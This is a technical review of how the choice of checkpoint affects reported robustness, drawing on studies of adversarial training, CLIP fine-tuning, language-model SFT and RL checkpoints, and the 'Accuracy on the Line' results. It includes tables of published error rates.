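Rice and colleagues trained a wide residual network, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, dividing the learning rate by 10 at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error fell to 43.2% soon after the first reduction in learning rate, then rose to an average of 51.4% over the last five epochs, although robust error on the training images kept falling. They named this pattern robust overfitting. In ordinary training, test performance tends to improve gradually until the end, so a developer who keeps the last checkpoint loses little.

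The same thing happened on every data set tested. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. "Best" in the table means the checkpoint with the lowest robust test error, and "end" means the average over the last five epochs.

| Data set | Limit on the change | Robust error, best (%) | Robust error, end (%) | Clean error, best (%) | Clean error, end (%) |
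|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| SVHN | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 11.3 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 39.9 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 37.0 | 50.5 |
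| ImageNet | $\ell_2$ (the paper gives conflicting limits) | 63.0 | 94.8 | 40.1 | 63.2 |

The ImageNet results come from further training networks that other researchers had released. The $\ell_\infty$ network's robust error started at 66.4%, fell to 62.7% at the best checkpoint, and then got much worse. Its errors also fluctuated a lot over the last five epochs, with a standard deviation of about 9 points for robust error and 14 for clean error.

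Lowering the learning rate more smoothly did not prevent robust overfitting, and it made the best checkpoint less robust than the sudden drop did. Ending the run earlier can avoid the overfitting. With single-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a 50-epoch run finished with a robust error of 53.2%, about as good as the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run (53.7%). But too few epochs gave a worse network, and too many brought the overfitting back. A researcher who tunes the length of the run and reports the last checkpoint has therefore still selected a model.

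### Which checkpoint clean selection would have kept

On CIFAR-10 with the $\ell_\infty$ limit, clean error was 13.9% at the most robust checkpoint and averaged 13.4% over the last five epochs. At least one of those five must have had a clean error of 13.4% or less, so selection on clean test accuracy would have rejected the most robust checkpoint. We can't tell from these averages alone which checkpoint it would have kept, because one in between may have had an even lower clean error. If it had kept one of the last five, the selection loss would have been about 8 points and the gain in clean accuracy about half a point.

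With 1,000 clean validation images, that half-point difference would be hard to tell from noise (the standard error is about 1.1 points), so the choice among the later checkpoints would be close to random. It would rarely land on a checkpoint with low robust error, because robust error was low only briefly and most of its rise came soon after the first drop in the learning rate.

Clean error was lower at the end of training than at the most robust checkpoint in five of the eight experiments. In the other three it was higher, by 2.4 points on CIFAR-100 and by 13.5 and 23.1 points on ImageNet. Selecting checkpoints on clean validation data would probably have avoided much of the drop on ImageNet, where clean and robust accuracy fell together, even if it missed the most robust checkpoint.

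### The comparison with TRADES

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, a method that seemed to be a large advance over plain adversarial training. Like stability training, TRADES adds a penalty to the loss when the network's predictions on an input and an altered copy of it differ. Stability training typically makes the copy by adding random noise, whereas TRADES uses PGD to find the copy that makes the penalty as large as possible. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10, TRADES had a robust accuracy of 56.61%, compared with 0.15% for stability training.

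The TRADES figure corresponds to a robust error of 43.4%. An earlier network from plain adversarial training had an error of 53.0% under the same attack, so TRADES appeared almost 10 points better.

Rice and colleagues found that much of this lead depended on the choice of checkpoint. The TRADES paper describes 100 epochs of training, with the learning rate dropping at epoch 75, but the released code stops after 76. When Rice and colleagues ran all 100 epochs, the checkpoint just after the drop had the lowest robust error on the test images. They then chose a checkpoint for plain adversarial training by the same measure and compared the two methods under two attacks.

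| Attack used for the test | Plain adversarial training, robust error (%) | TRADES, robust error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' PGD, 20 steps of 0.003 | 42.3 | 43.4 |
| Rice and colleagues' PGD, 10 steps of 2/255 | 43.2 | 45.0 |

The second attack is slightly stronger despite having fewer steps. Plain adversarial training did better under both, by 1.1 and 1.8 points.

For the end of training, the paper lists robust errors of 51.4% for plain adversarial training and 50.6% for TRADES. This reverses their order at the best checkpoints, because error then rose by 8.2 points for plain adversarial training and 5.6 for TRADES. It is unclear which attack produced the 50.6%. If it was the weaker one, the two methods would be roughly level under the stronger attack. Either way, plain adversarial training loses its lead. Selecting checkpoints on clean data would probably have had a similar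 effect, since both methods had lower clean error at the end.

These results do not establish that plain adversarial training is better than TRADES. The differences are small, and the two papers disagree about the network's depth, which Rice and colleagues give as 28 layers and Zhang and colleagues as 34. The two methods are also nearly level on *RobustBench*, the public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain. Under a stronger attack, a network from the overfitting study has 53.42% robust accuracy and the TRADES network has 53.08%, but the first network is twice as wide. The safer conclusion is that TRADES had no clear advantage once both methods could use an early checkpoint.

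### Optimizers ranked at two checkpoints

The same problem affects recent comparisons. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon and AdamW with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the default method for updating the weights in adversarial training. For each optimizer, it reported results for the last checkpoint and for the one with the best robust accuracy on a small validation set. The table gives the results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with the $\ell_\infty$ limit.

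| Procedure | Clean accuracy, best (%) | Clean accuracy, last (%) | Robust accuracy, best (%) | Robust accuracy, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 80.0 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 37.2 |
| AdamW | 69.9 | 72.4 | 42.5 | 41.4 |
| Muon | 83.2 | 86.0 | 46.7 | 43.8 |

Between these two checkpoints, clean selection would keep the last one for all three procedures. SGD would then appear about 4 points less robust than AdamW, although SGD's best checkpoint is 1.6 points more robust than AdamW's. Muon is the most robust of the three at either checkpoint.

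On ImageNet, selecting checkpoints by clean accuracy would keep the more robust checkpoint for SGD but the less robust one for Muon. With SGD, clean accuracy fell from 56.0% to 51.0% as robust accuracy fell from 22.2% to 8.4%. With Muon, clean accuracy rose from 48.4% to 50.9% while robust accuracy fell from 19.0% to 9.3%. The selection rule alone would therefore widen SGD's lead in robust accuracy from about 3 points to 13.

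### Choosing on attacked images

The obvious remedy is to attack the validation images too. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, attacked them during training, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on them. With an 18-layer network, this checkpoint had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint in the run, chosen on the test images.

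The method came within 0.2 points of the best, even though a sample of 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points at this error rate. Robust overfitting causes a change large enough for a small sample to detect, and measuring every checkpoint on the same images cancels part of the noise. The result also suggests that choosing a checkpoint on the test images, as in the TRADES comparison, inflates the figures only a little. The serious bias in that comparison came from giving one method an early checkpoint and the other a late one.

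Checking robustness after every epoch adds little computation. A 10-step attack on 1,000 images takes about 10,000 forward and backward passes. One epoch of 10-step adversarial training on the other 49,000 images takes about 539,000, so the check adds roughly 2%. For single-step adversarial training, which needs about 98,000 passes per epoch, the check adds 10%. The developer also loses 1,000 training images and perhaps a little clean accuracy.

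Rice and colleagues also tried penalizing large weights, training on blended images, and cutout, which hides a square of each image. Even with the best setting for each, none of these methods had a lower robust error at the end of training than early stopping alone. Adding 500,000 extra images with machine-made labels lowered the error to 40.2%, but only when combined with early stopping, because robust error varied by almost 10 points between late epochs.

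### When the validation attack is too weak

Researchers usually validate with a weaker attack than they use for the final test. The test is often AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, including one that does not use gradients. According to *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, AutoAttack took about 115 and 177 hours to evaluate the top two networks on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10. That is too long to repeat after every epoch, so validation typically uses 10-step PGD (PGD-10).

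A weak attack overestimates robustness, but this doesn't affect selection if it overestimates every candidate equally. The trouble comes when some candidates resist the weak attack and fail against the strong one. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found such a case on CIFAR-100. These two networks differ only in their seed:

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-10 (%) | Square Attack (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
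|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6 | 24.4 | 24.3 | 20.3 |
| Unstable | 55.9 | 28.7 | 12.2 | 10.4 |

A developer who chose between these networks by PGD-10 or clean accuracy would pick the unstable one and lose about 10 points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The cause is gradient masking, in which the loss changes so irregularly around an image that its gradient no longer leads PGD to the harmful changes. Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that works without gradients, still finds them.

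This happened often. With the settings used for these two networks, 7 of 10 seeds were unstable, meaning that accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD-10 than under Square Attack. With the stronger TRADES penalty used for the 56.61% result, none of 10 seeds were unstable. Running Square Attack on a few candidates would check for this with little compute, since an attack that doesn't use gradients should not normally reduce accuracy more than one that does.

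In single-step adversarial training, robustness to PGD may collapse within a single epoch while the network still resists the attack it trained on. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. Rice and colleagues distinguish it from robust overfitting, in which performance on test images declines under the attack used in training. A stronger attack reveals catastrophic overfitting even on the training images, but detecting robust overfitting requires new images.

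In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved the network every 100 batches during such a collapse. Between two checkpoints, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, while accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%. Accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86%. Validation on clean images or with the three-step attack would therefore have favored the collapsed network.

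PGD-10 does not catch every failure either. Pan also trained four networks with a new single-step method, keeping the checkpoint from each run with the best PGD-10 accuracy on validation images. Two runs collapsed. AutoAttack accuracy averaged 29.1% over all four runs and 50.7% over the two that did not collapse, which implies about 7.5% for the other two. In one collapsed run, PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images stayed high even though the network was no longer robust on the test images.

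Validating with only one type of attack can also miss a loss of robustness to another. When Yan and colleagues trained a larger network with Muon against both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks (the latter limit the sum of all changes), $\ell_\infty$ accuracy fell only from 40.0% at the best checkpoint to 37.9% at the last. Over the same period, $\ell_1$ accuracy fell from 47.7% to 11.1% and clean accuracy rose by 10 points. Validation with $\ell_\infty$ attacks alone would have missed the large drop in $\ell_1$ accuracy. Yan and colleagues recommend selecting checkpoints by the share of validation images that the network classifies correctly under every type of attack.

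Resistance to attacks is also a poor guide to accuracy under some ordinary distortions. Croce and colleagues give an example in which a network from the overfitting study classified 22.0% of images correctly in heavy artificial fog, compared with 74.4% for a network with ordinary training. For such distortions, a developer would need other validation images, like the noisy and blurred ones used with Patch Gaussian, a data augmentation method.

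### Current practice

Robust overfitting remains a problem. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that it is mild on CIFAR-10 when attacks can change each color value by up to 2/255, and more severe at larger limits. Some newer training methods largely avoid it. In Yan and colleagues' experiments on the CIFAR-10 network in the table above, sharpness-aware minimization, which also perturbs the weights during training, gave a robust accuracy of 46.1% at the best checkpoint and 46.2% at the last.

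Many papers now report both the best and the last checkpoint, which helps readers see what kind of improvement a method offers. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), BETA-AT is about as robust as its rivals when each method uses its best validation checkpoint, but far more robust when each uses its last, because its robustness does not deteriorate. Readers who saw only the last checkpoints might have concluded that BETA-AT reaches a higher level of robustness than other methods can.

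Selecting checkpoints on attacked validation images is also common. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) uses PGD on validation images for early stopping and stronger attacks for the final test. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which reimplements more than 20 fast adversarial training methods in a shared code base, has a similar rule. According to *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), the benchmark sets aside 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, keeps the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on them, and tests it with several attacks, including AutoAttack. The same rule applies to every method, but it can still pick a bad checkpoint for a method that produces gradient masking. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) warns that the last checkpoint may do better against other attacks than the "best" one picked by PGD-10.

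Pan also uses the validation score to correct training. If PGD-10 accuracy falls more than 8 points below its previous best, the program replaces the weights with a running average of their recent values. None of the four CIFAR-10 runs with this safeguard collapsed, and their AutoAttack accuracy averaged 50.45%. However, four runs are too few to rule out a substantial failure rate.

RobustBench standardizes the final test but not the choice of checkpoint. For example, its entry restrictions exclude networks with random outputs, because randomness can make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network much more robust, but no restriction covers how a developer selected the network. An entrant could therefore choose a checkpoint using the leaderboard's own test images, although the experiment with 1,000 held-out images suggests that the entrant would gain little from this.

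## Fine-tuning pre-trained models: robustness lost while clean accuracy still rises

Robustness can also decline late in training when no attacks are involved. This often happens when a developer fine-tunes a large, general model on one task. The model may start out quite robust, and fine-tuning can reduce that robustness while clean accuracy is still rising.

### Pre-training, zero-shot use and fine-tuning

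Pre-training is a first round of training on a very large and varied dataset. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, was pre-trained on pairs of images and captions from the web. One part of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for text. Pre-training adjusts both parts so that an image's numbers are more similar to those of its own caption than to those of other captions.

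This lets CLIP classify images without labelled examples of the task, which is known as zero-shot use. The developer writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and CLIP picks the class whose caption best matches the image.

Fine-tuning continues training a pre-trained model on labelled examples of one task. It can change all the weights (end-to-end fine-tuning) or only the last layer. For a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet, the clean validation data are held-out ImageNet photographs.

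### Effective robustness

Models with higher clean accuracy usually have higher shifted accuracy too, so a high shifted accuracy may just reflect a generally better model. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated the two with a measure called effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = A_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta(A_{\text{clean}}(f)).$$

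Here $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy that an ordinary model with clean accuracy $x$ would have. Researchers estimate it by fitting a straight line to the results of many ordinary models, after converting each accuracy $x$ to $\log(x/(1-x))$.

ImageNetV2 is a shifted test set of new photographs that researchers collected by following ImageNet's original procedure. In one published fit for this set, the line has a slope of 0.9225 and an intercept of −0.4896, so an ordinary model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet should have about 62.8% on ImageNetV2. A model with the same ImageNet accuracy but 66% on ImageNetV2 has an effective robustness of 3.2 points.

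A high value does not make a model the best choice for shifted data. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. They call the first more robust, but the second classifies more of the shifted images correctly. They therefore recommend also reporting how much a robustness method changes accuracy on the shifted data.

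### Effective robustness during fine-tuning

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured effective robustness after every epoch of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Six of their networks came pre-trained on ImageNet. The others were residual networks of three sizes, pre-trained on ImageNet, on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, or on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images. The shifted test set for CIFAR-10 was the newly collected CIFAR-10.1. For ImageNet, they used ImageNetV2, ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) and ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions).

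Networks that started from random weights had almost no effective robustness at any point in training. In pre-trained networks, effective robustness rose, peaked in the middle of fine-tuning, and then declined. By the end it had vanished on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, though some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Changing the learning rate or loss function, or training only the last layer, made little difference to this pattern. Larger networks and larger pre-training datasets generally gave a higher peak.

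Fine-tuning may reduce robustness because the network forgets its earlier training. To test this, Andreassen and colleagues mixed pre-training images into the fine-tuning data. With mixing, a network's ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 63% as it learned CIFAR-10, compared with a fall to 39% without mixing. But preserving accuracy on the old task did not help the network retain its effective robustness.

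A researcher who tested only final checkpoints would conclude that pre-training on JFT gives no effective robustness on ImageNetV2, even though a checkpoint from the middle of fine-tuning would show some. However, shifted accuracy kept rising as effective robustness fell. Selecting on clean accuracy would have kept a late checkpoint with little effective robustness but higher shifted accuracy than the checkpoint where effective robustness peaked, so these results do not show that clean selection lowers shifted accuracy.

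### When shifted accuracy itself falls

CLIP's accuracy on shifted data did fall after fine-tuning. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a large CLIP model end-to-end on ImageNet and tested it on five shifted sets. These were the three described above plus ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that an earlier network misclassified.

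| Test set | Zero-shot accuracy (%) | Fine-tuned accuracy (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (clean) | 76.6 | 86.2 | +9.6 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 76.8 | +6.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 79.8 | −9.2 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 57.9 | −3.0 |
| ObjectNet | 68.5 | 63.3 | −5.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.6 | 65.4 | −12.2 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.3 | 68.6 | −4.7 |

On ImageNetV2, the fitted line predicts 64.7% accuracy for the zero-shot model and 76.9% for the fine-tuned one. Effective robustness therefore fell from 5.8 points to about zero, even though accuracy rose by 6.3 points. Accuracy fell on the other four sets. Choosing between the two networks by ImageNet accuracy would favor the fine-tuned one, whose average accuracy under distribution shift is 4.7 points lower.

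Later studies found similar losses. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports that full fine-tuning raised clean accuracy but substantially lowered accuracy on shifted data for every CLIP architecture tested. More pre-training data does not reliably prevent the loss. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang and Cheung, 2024) reports that, after fine-tuning on small data sets, models pre-trained on the largest and most varied collections lost more robustness than those pre-trained on smaller ones, and ended up less robust. This collapse appeared in CLIP models but not in models pre-trained on labelled images.

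### Why clean selection tends to keep a late checkpoint

A simple model of fine-tuning explains the timing. Suppose that a fraction $\kappa$ of each gain in clean accuracy carries over to shifted data, and that fine-tuning also does some damage $D(t)$ that only shifted data reveal. At time $t$, shifted accuracy then changes at the rate

$$A'_{\text{shift}}(t) = \kappa A'_{\text{clean}}(t) - D'(t).$$

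Early in fine-tuning, the network learns the task quickly, so the gain that carries over to shifted data is large, and both clean and shifted accuracy rise. The gains in clean accuracy then shrink, because the network already classifies most of the easier images correctly. If the damage to robustness continues at the same pace, it eventually exceeds the gain that carries over, and shifted accuracy starts to fall while clean accuracy is still rising. When clean accuracy peaks, there is no gain left to offset the damage, so the best checkpoint for shifted data must come earlier.

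In an invented example, clean accuracy rises by 6, 2, 1 and 0.3 points in four successive epochs. With $\kappa = 0.8$ and 1 point of damage per epoch, shifted accuracy changes by +3.8, +0.6, −0.2 and −0.76 points. Clean selection keeps the fourth checkpoint, but the second is best on shifted data, so the selection loss is 0.96 points.

Effective robustness peaks even earlier than shifted accuracy, because it begins to fall as soon as shifted accuracy rises more slowly than expected from the gains in clean accuracy.

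Clean accuracy often peaks at the end of fine-tuning. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), the final checkpoint had the highest ImageNet validation accuracy in all 24 ImageNet runs, which covered six pre-trained models. But choosing a late checkpoint does little harm if fine-tuning reduces robustness only slightly, as on ImageNetV2. Selection on clean data may also pick an early checkpoint if the fine-tuning set is so small that the network soon overfits.

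Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) point out in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets* that comparing different models after the same number of epochs can miss the trade-off, because it may only appear across the checkpoints of a single model.

### Learning rates and weight averaging

Clean accuracy is also a poor guide for choosing fine-tuning settings. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model for 10 epochs with learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁶. The two networks differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under distribution shift. A 0.3-point lead is weak evidence even of which network is better on clean images. In a wider comparison, raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ improved ImageNet accuracy by 5 points but reduced accuracy under distribution shift by 8.

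Their remedy was to average the original and fine-tuned models. If $\theta_0$ are the zero-shot weights and $\theta_1$ the fine-tuned weights, the new network has the weights

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1.$$

The mixing coefficient $\alpha$ runs from 0 (the zero-shot model) to 1 (the fine-tuned model). Averaging two networks trained from separate random starting points normally gives a useless network. But here $\theta_1$ was fine-tuned from $\theta_0$, and accuracy stays high all along the line between them. The averaged model is a single network and takes no more compute to run than either original.

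With $\alpha = 0.5$, the large CLIP model had 86.8% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 76.9% on the five shifted sets. These are 0.6 and 8.3 points higher than the fine-tuned model's accuracies, and the shifted average is also 3.6 points above the zero-shot model's.

Averaging makes the result depend less on selection. Ordinary fine-tuning gave poor robustness at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, but averaging removed the conflict between clean and shifted accuracy even at that rate. Lowering the learning rate, training for fewer epochs and stopping early all failed to match the best combinations of clean and shifted accuracy along the line. Trying another value of $\alpha$ requires a new test but no new training.

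### Choosing the mixing coefficient

The developer still has to choose $\alpha$. Wortsman and colleagues published results for values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, so we can calculate how much shifted accuracy a developer loses by choosing $\alpha$ for ImageNet accuracy. The table gives average shifted accuracy after end-to-end fine-tuning for the two CLIP models and for ALIGN, a similar model with different pre-training data. Several values of $\alpha$ tie for the highest ImageNet accuracy at the published precision, so the table shows the choice based on clean accuracy as a range.

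| Model | Zero-shot (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | $\alpha = 0.5$ (%) | $\alpha$ with best ImageNet accuracy (%) | $\alpha$ with best shifted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, smaller | 58.1 | 53.8 | 63.0 | 59.8–61.4 | 63.5 |
| CLIP, larger | 73.3 | 68.6 | 76.9 | 74.9–76.0 | 77.4 |
| ALIGN | 74.6 | 75.0 | 78.4 | 75.6–76.2 | 78.4 |

Choosing $\alpha$ by clean accuracy loses between 1.4 and 3.7 points of shifted accuracy relative to the best $\alpha$, depending on the model and how the developer breaks the tie. The chosen $\alpha$ is again too close to the fine-tuned model. For the larger CLIP model, ImageNet accuracy is highest for $\alpha$ between 0.60 and 0.70, while shifted accuracy is highest at 0.35. Using the fine-tuned CLIP models without averaging would lose much more, 9.7 and 8.8 points against the same best values.

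The paper also lists "optimal $\alpha$" results of 87.1% on ImageNet and 77.4% on shifted data for the larger CLIP model. No single network achieved both, because the researchers used oracle selection separately for each column of the table.

Wortsman and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.5$ when the developer knows nothing about the shift. This is a good default for CLIP, but they could tell it was close to optimal only from results on shifted data. It suits some other models less well. For ALIGN, it gives ImageNet accuracy 2 points lower than the best value does. For BASIC-L, another model pre-trained on images and text, it gives 83.4% accuracy on shifted data, below the zero-shot model's 84.1%.

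Other researchers have chosen $\alpha$ on clean data. For one set of tumour images, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) chose from 0, 0.5 and 1 by taking the value with the highest clean validation score. *Infusing fine-grained visual knowledge to Vision-Language Models* (2025) criticizes this kind of tuning because data from the fine-tuning task cannot measure how much general knowledge the model has kept. It also notes that one earlier paper does not disclose the data used to set the mixing weights.

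### A case where clean selection is nearly adequate

With very few training images, clean selection can work well. Wang, Liu and Kong (2025), in *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition*, fine-tuned the smaller CLIP model on 16 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Their shifted accuracy is an average over the sets above except ObjectNet.

They also retrieved about 50 images per class from a public web collection to serve as a shifted validation set. Accuracy on these images fell throughout fine-tuning, so selecting on them alone would return the original model with no fine-tuning at all. They therefore combined two quantities for each checkpoint. $\Delta_{\text{train}}$ is its accuracy on the training images minus the lowest such accuracy of any checkpoint, and $\Delta_{\text{web}}$ is the same for the retrieved images. The score is their harmonic mean:

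$$\frac{2\,\Delta_{\text{train}}\,\Delta_{\text{web}}}{\Delta_{\text{train}} + \Delta_{\text{web}}}.$$

A checkpoint that is worst on either set scores zero, which rules out both the untouched model and the most heavily fine-tuned one.

| Selection rule | Clean accuracy (%) | Shifted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the last checkpoint | 72.32 | 59.33 |
| Highest ImageNet accuracy | 72.82 | 60.66 |
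| Highest combined score | 72.58 | 60.94 |

Choosing the checkpoint by clean validation accuracy gained 1.33 points of shifted accuracy over keeping the last checkpoint, and choosing by the combined score added only another 0.28. This is probably due to ordinary overfitting. Both clean and shifted accuracy had dropped after 50 epochs on 16,000 images, so the problem could be detected on a clean validation set.

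Clean accuracy was an even better guide to how many layers to fine-tune. Among the options tested, fine-tuning the top five layers gave the highest clean accuracy, 73.41%, with a shifted accuracy of 61.74%. Fine-tuning four layers gave the highest shifted accuracy, 61.80%, so selecting on clean accuracy would have lost only 0.06 points of shifted accuracy.

However, this form of clean selection was unrealistic because it used ImageNet's 50,000 labelled test images, about three times as many as the training set. A developer with that many labelled images would train on most of them. The advantage of the combined score is that it needs no held-out images from the task.

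### Language models: the best checkpoint may be early or late

The choice of checkpoint has also affected a well-known claim about language models, "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", which summarizes earlier experiments. Developers often train these models in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce worked answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own answers and receives a reward for correct ones.

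Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, tested this claim at many checkpoints during supervised fine-tuning, not only at the end. In one task, the model had to write an equation that makes 24 from the values of four playing cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the shifted test.

For a Llama model with 11 billion parameters, accuracy on shifted data peaked at checkpoint 140, but supervised fine-tuning ran to checkpoint 1,100. Between those checkpoints, loss on clean test examples kept falling and clean accuracy kept rising, so selection on clean data would have chosen a checkpoint long after the peak. For a Qwen model, the peak came at checkpoint 120 of 800. Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy on shifted data, as is popularly claimed, but on all three tasks some earlier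 supervised checkpoint did better than the model after reinforcement learning.

They found a similar pattern with more realistic training on mathematical reasoning. In the table, the clean score is an average over mathematics benchmarks, and the shifted score is an average over six benchmarks of other abilities, including scientific knowledge, safety and instruction following.

| Model | Checkpoint | Clean score | Shifted score |
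|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion weights | Supervised, best on shifted data | 59.68 | 55.26 |
| | Supervised, last | 62.47 | 51.11 |
| | After reinforcement learning | 62.87 | 54.64 |
| Qwen, 3 billion weights | Supervised, best on shifted data | 48.45 | 46.36 |
| | Supervised, last | 51.04 | 41.98 |
| | After reinforcement learning | 50.82 | 43.57 |

Selection on clean validation data would keep the later of each model's two supervised checkpoints, which scores more than 4 points lower than the earlier one on the shifted benchmarks. For the larger model, two benchmarks account for about two-thirds of the drop. One tests whether the model follows explicit instructions, and the other tests whether it avoids repeating common falsehoods.

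The comparison with reinforcement learning is less certain. Jin and colleagues picked the best supervised checkpoint by its shifted scores but used the final model from reinforcement learning. This oracle selection favors supervised fine-tuning and could explain its small lead of 0.62 points on the larger model. Its 2.79-point lead on the smaller model is more convincing. Reinforcement learning does not always restore lost abilities. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), language-model agents' success on tasks outside their training domain declined throughout reinforcement learning, though less so in domains that an earlier round of supervised fine-tuning had covered.

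An early checkpoint can also make a method look worse than it is. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on long mathematical solutions for one epoch and reproduced the finding that such training helps little in other areas. In eight-epoch runs, scores on several benchmarks outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and rose above those of the original model. Mathematics scores also trended upward, so clean selection would have favored a late checkpoint, which was a good choice for those benchmarks. Whether a late checkpoint does better or worse outside the training domain therefore depends on the model and training data, and a developer cannot infer it from the clean curve.

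Clean selection for language models also depends on which score the developer uses. Validation loss measures how much probability the model gives to a reference answer, while task success measures whether the model's own answer works. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), a study of language-model agents, validation loss was lowest after the first epoch in 10 of 11 runs, but the checkpoint with the highest task success always came from the third epoch or later. There was no shift between these tasks, so the disagreement came from the scores. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that selecting on generated answers to mathematics problems worked better than selecting on validation loss, but could not establish that either rule was better than keeping the last checkpoint.

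Another option is a validation set that deliberately differs from the training data. In *SuperValid*, Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the main concepts from benchmark questions and write 86,102 new texts about them. Across three models with different architectures and training data mixtures, loss on these texts predicted benchmark scores better than loss on data from the training distribution did. However, the texts are based on those same benchmarks, so using them to choose a checkpoint and then reporting its scores on the benchmarks would be close to oracle selection.

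## Tumour images from new hospitals: when clean and shifted accuracy move in opposite directions

In adversarial training and fine-tuning, the last gains in clean accuracy often reduce robustness. Yet there is strong evidence for selecting models on clean data, above all from *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021). On many kinds of shifted data, shifted accuracy rose so regularly with clean accuracy that clean accuracy nearly determined it. This pattern did not hold on tumour images from several hospitals. On the same images, Teney and colleagues later found models whose accuracy at a new hospital fell as their clean accuracy rose.

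### A line through thousands of models

Miller and colleagues compared more than 3,000 models, from random forests and nearest-neighbor classifiers to large neural networks. The models differed in architecture, hyperparameters, seed, amount of training data and length of training. The researchers tested each model on clean and shifted data and plotted its shifted accuracy against its clean accuracy.

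They rescaled both axes with the probit transform, $\Phi^{-1}$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, and 97.7% becomes 2. The transform stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so the step from 98% to 99% is about ten times as long as the step from 50% to 51%. Without it, a straight line could fit the data only over a limited range, because no accuracy can exceed 100%.

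On the new axes, the points lay close to a rising line. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in transformed shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 (newly collected photographs) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
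| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pre-trained models | Photographs from other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Photographs from other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

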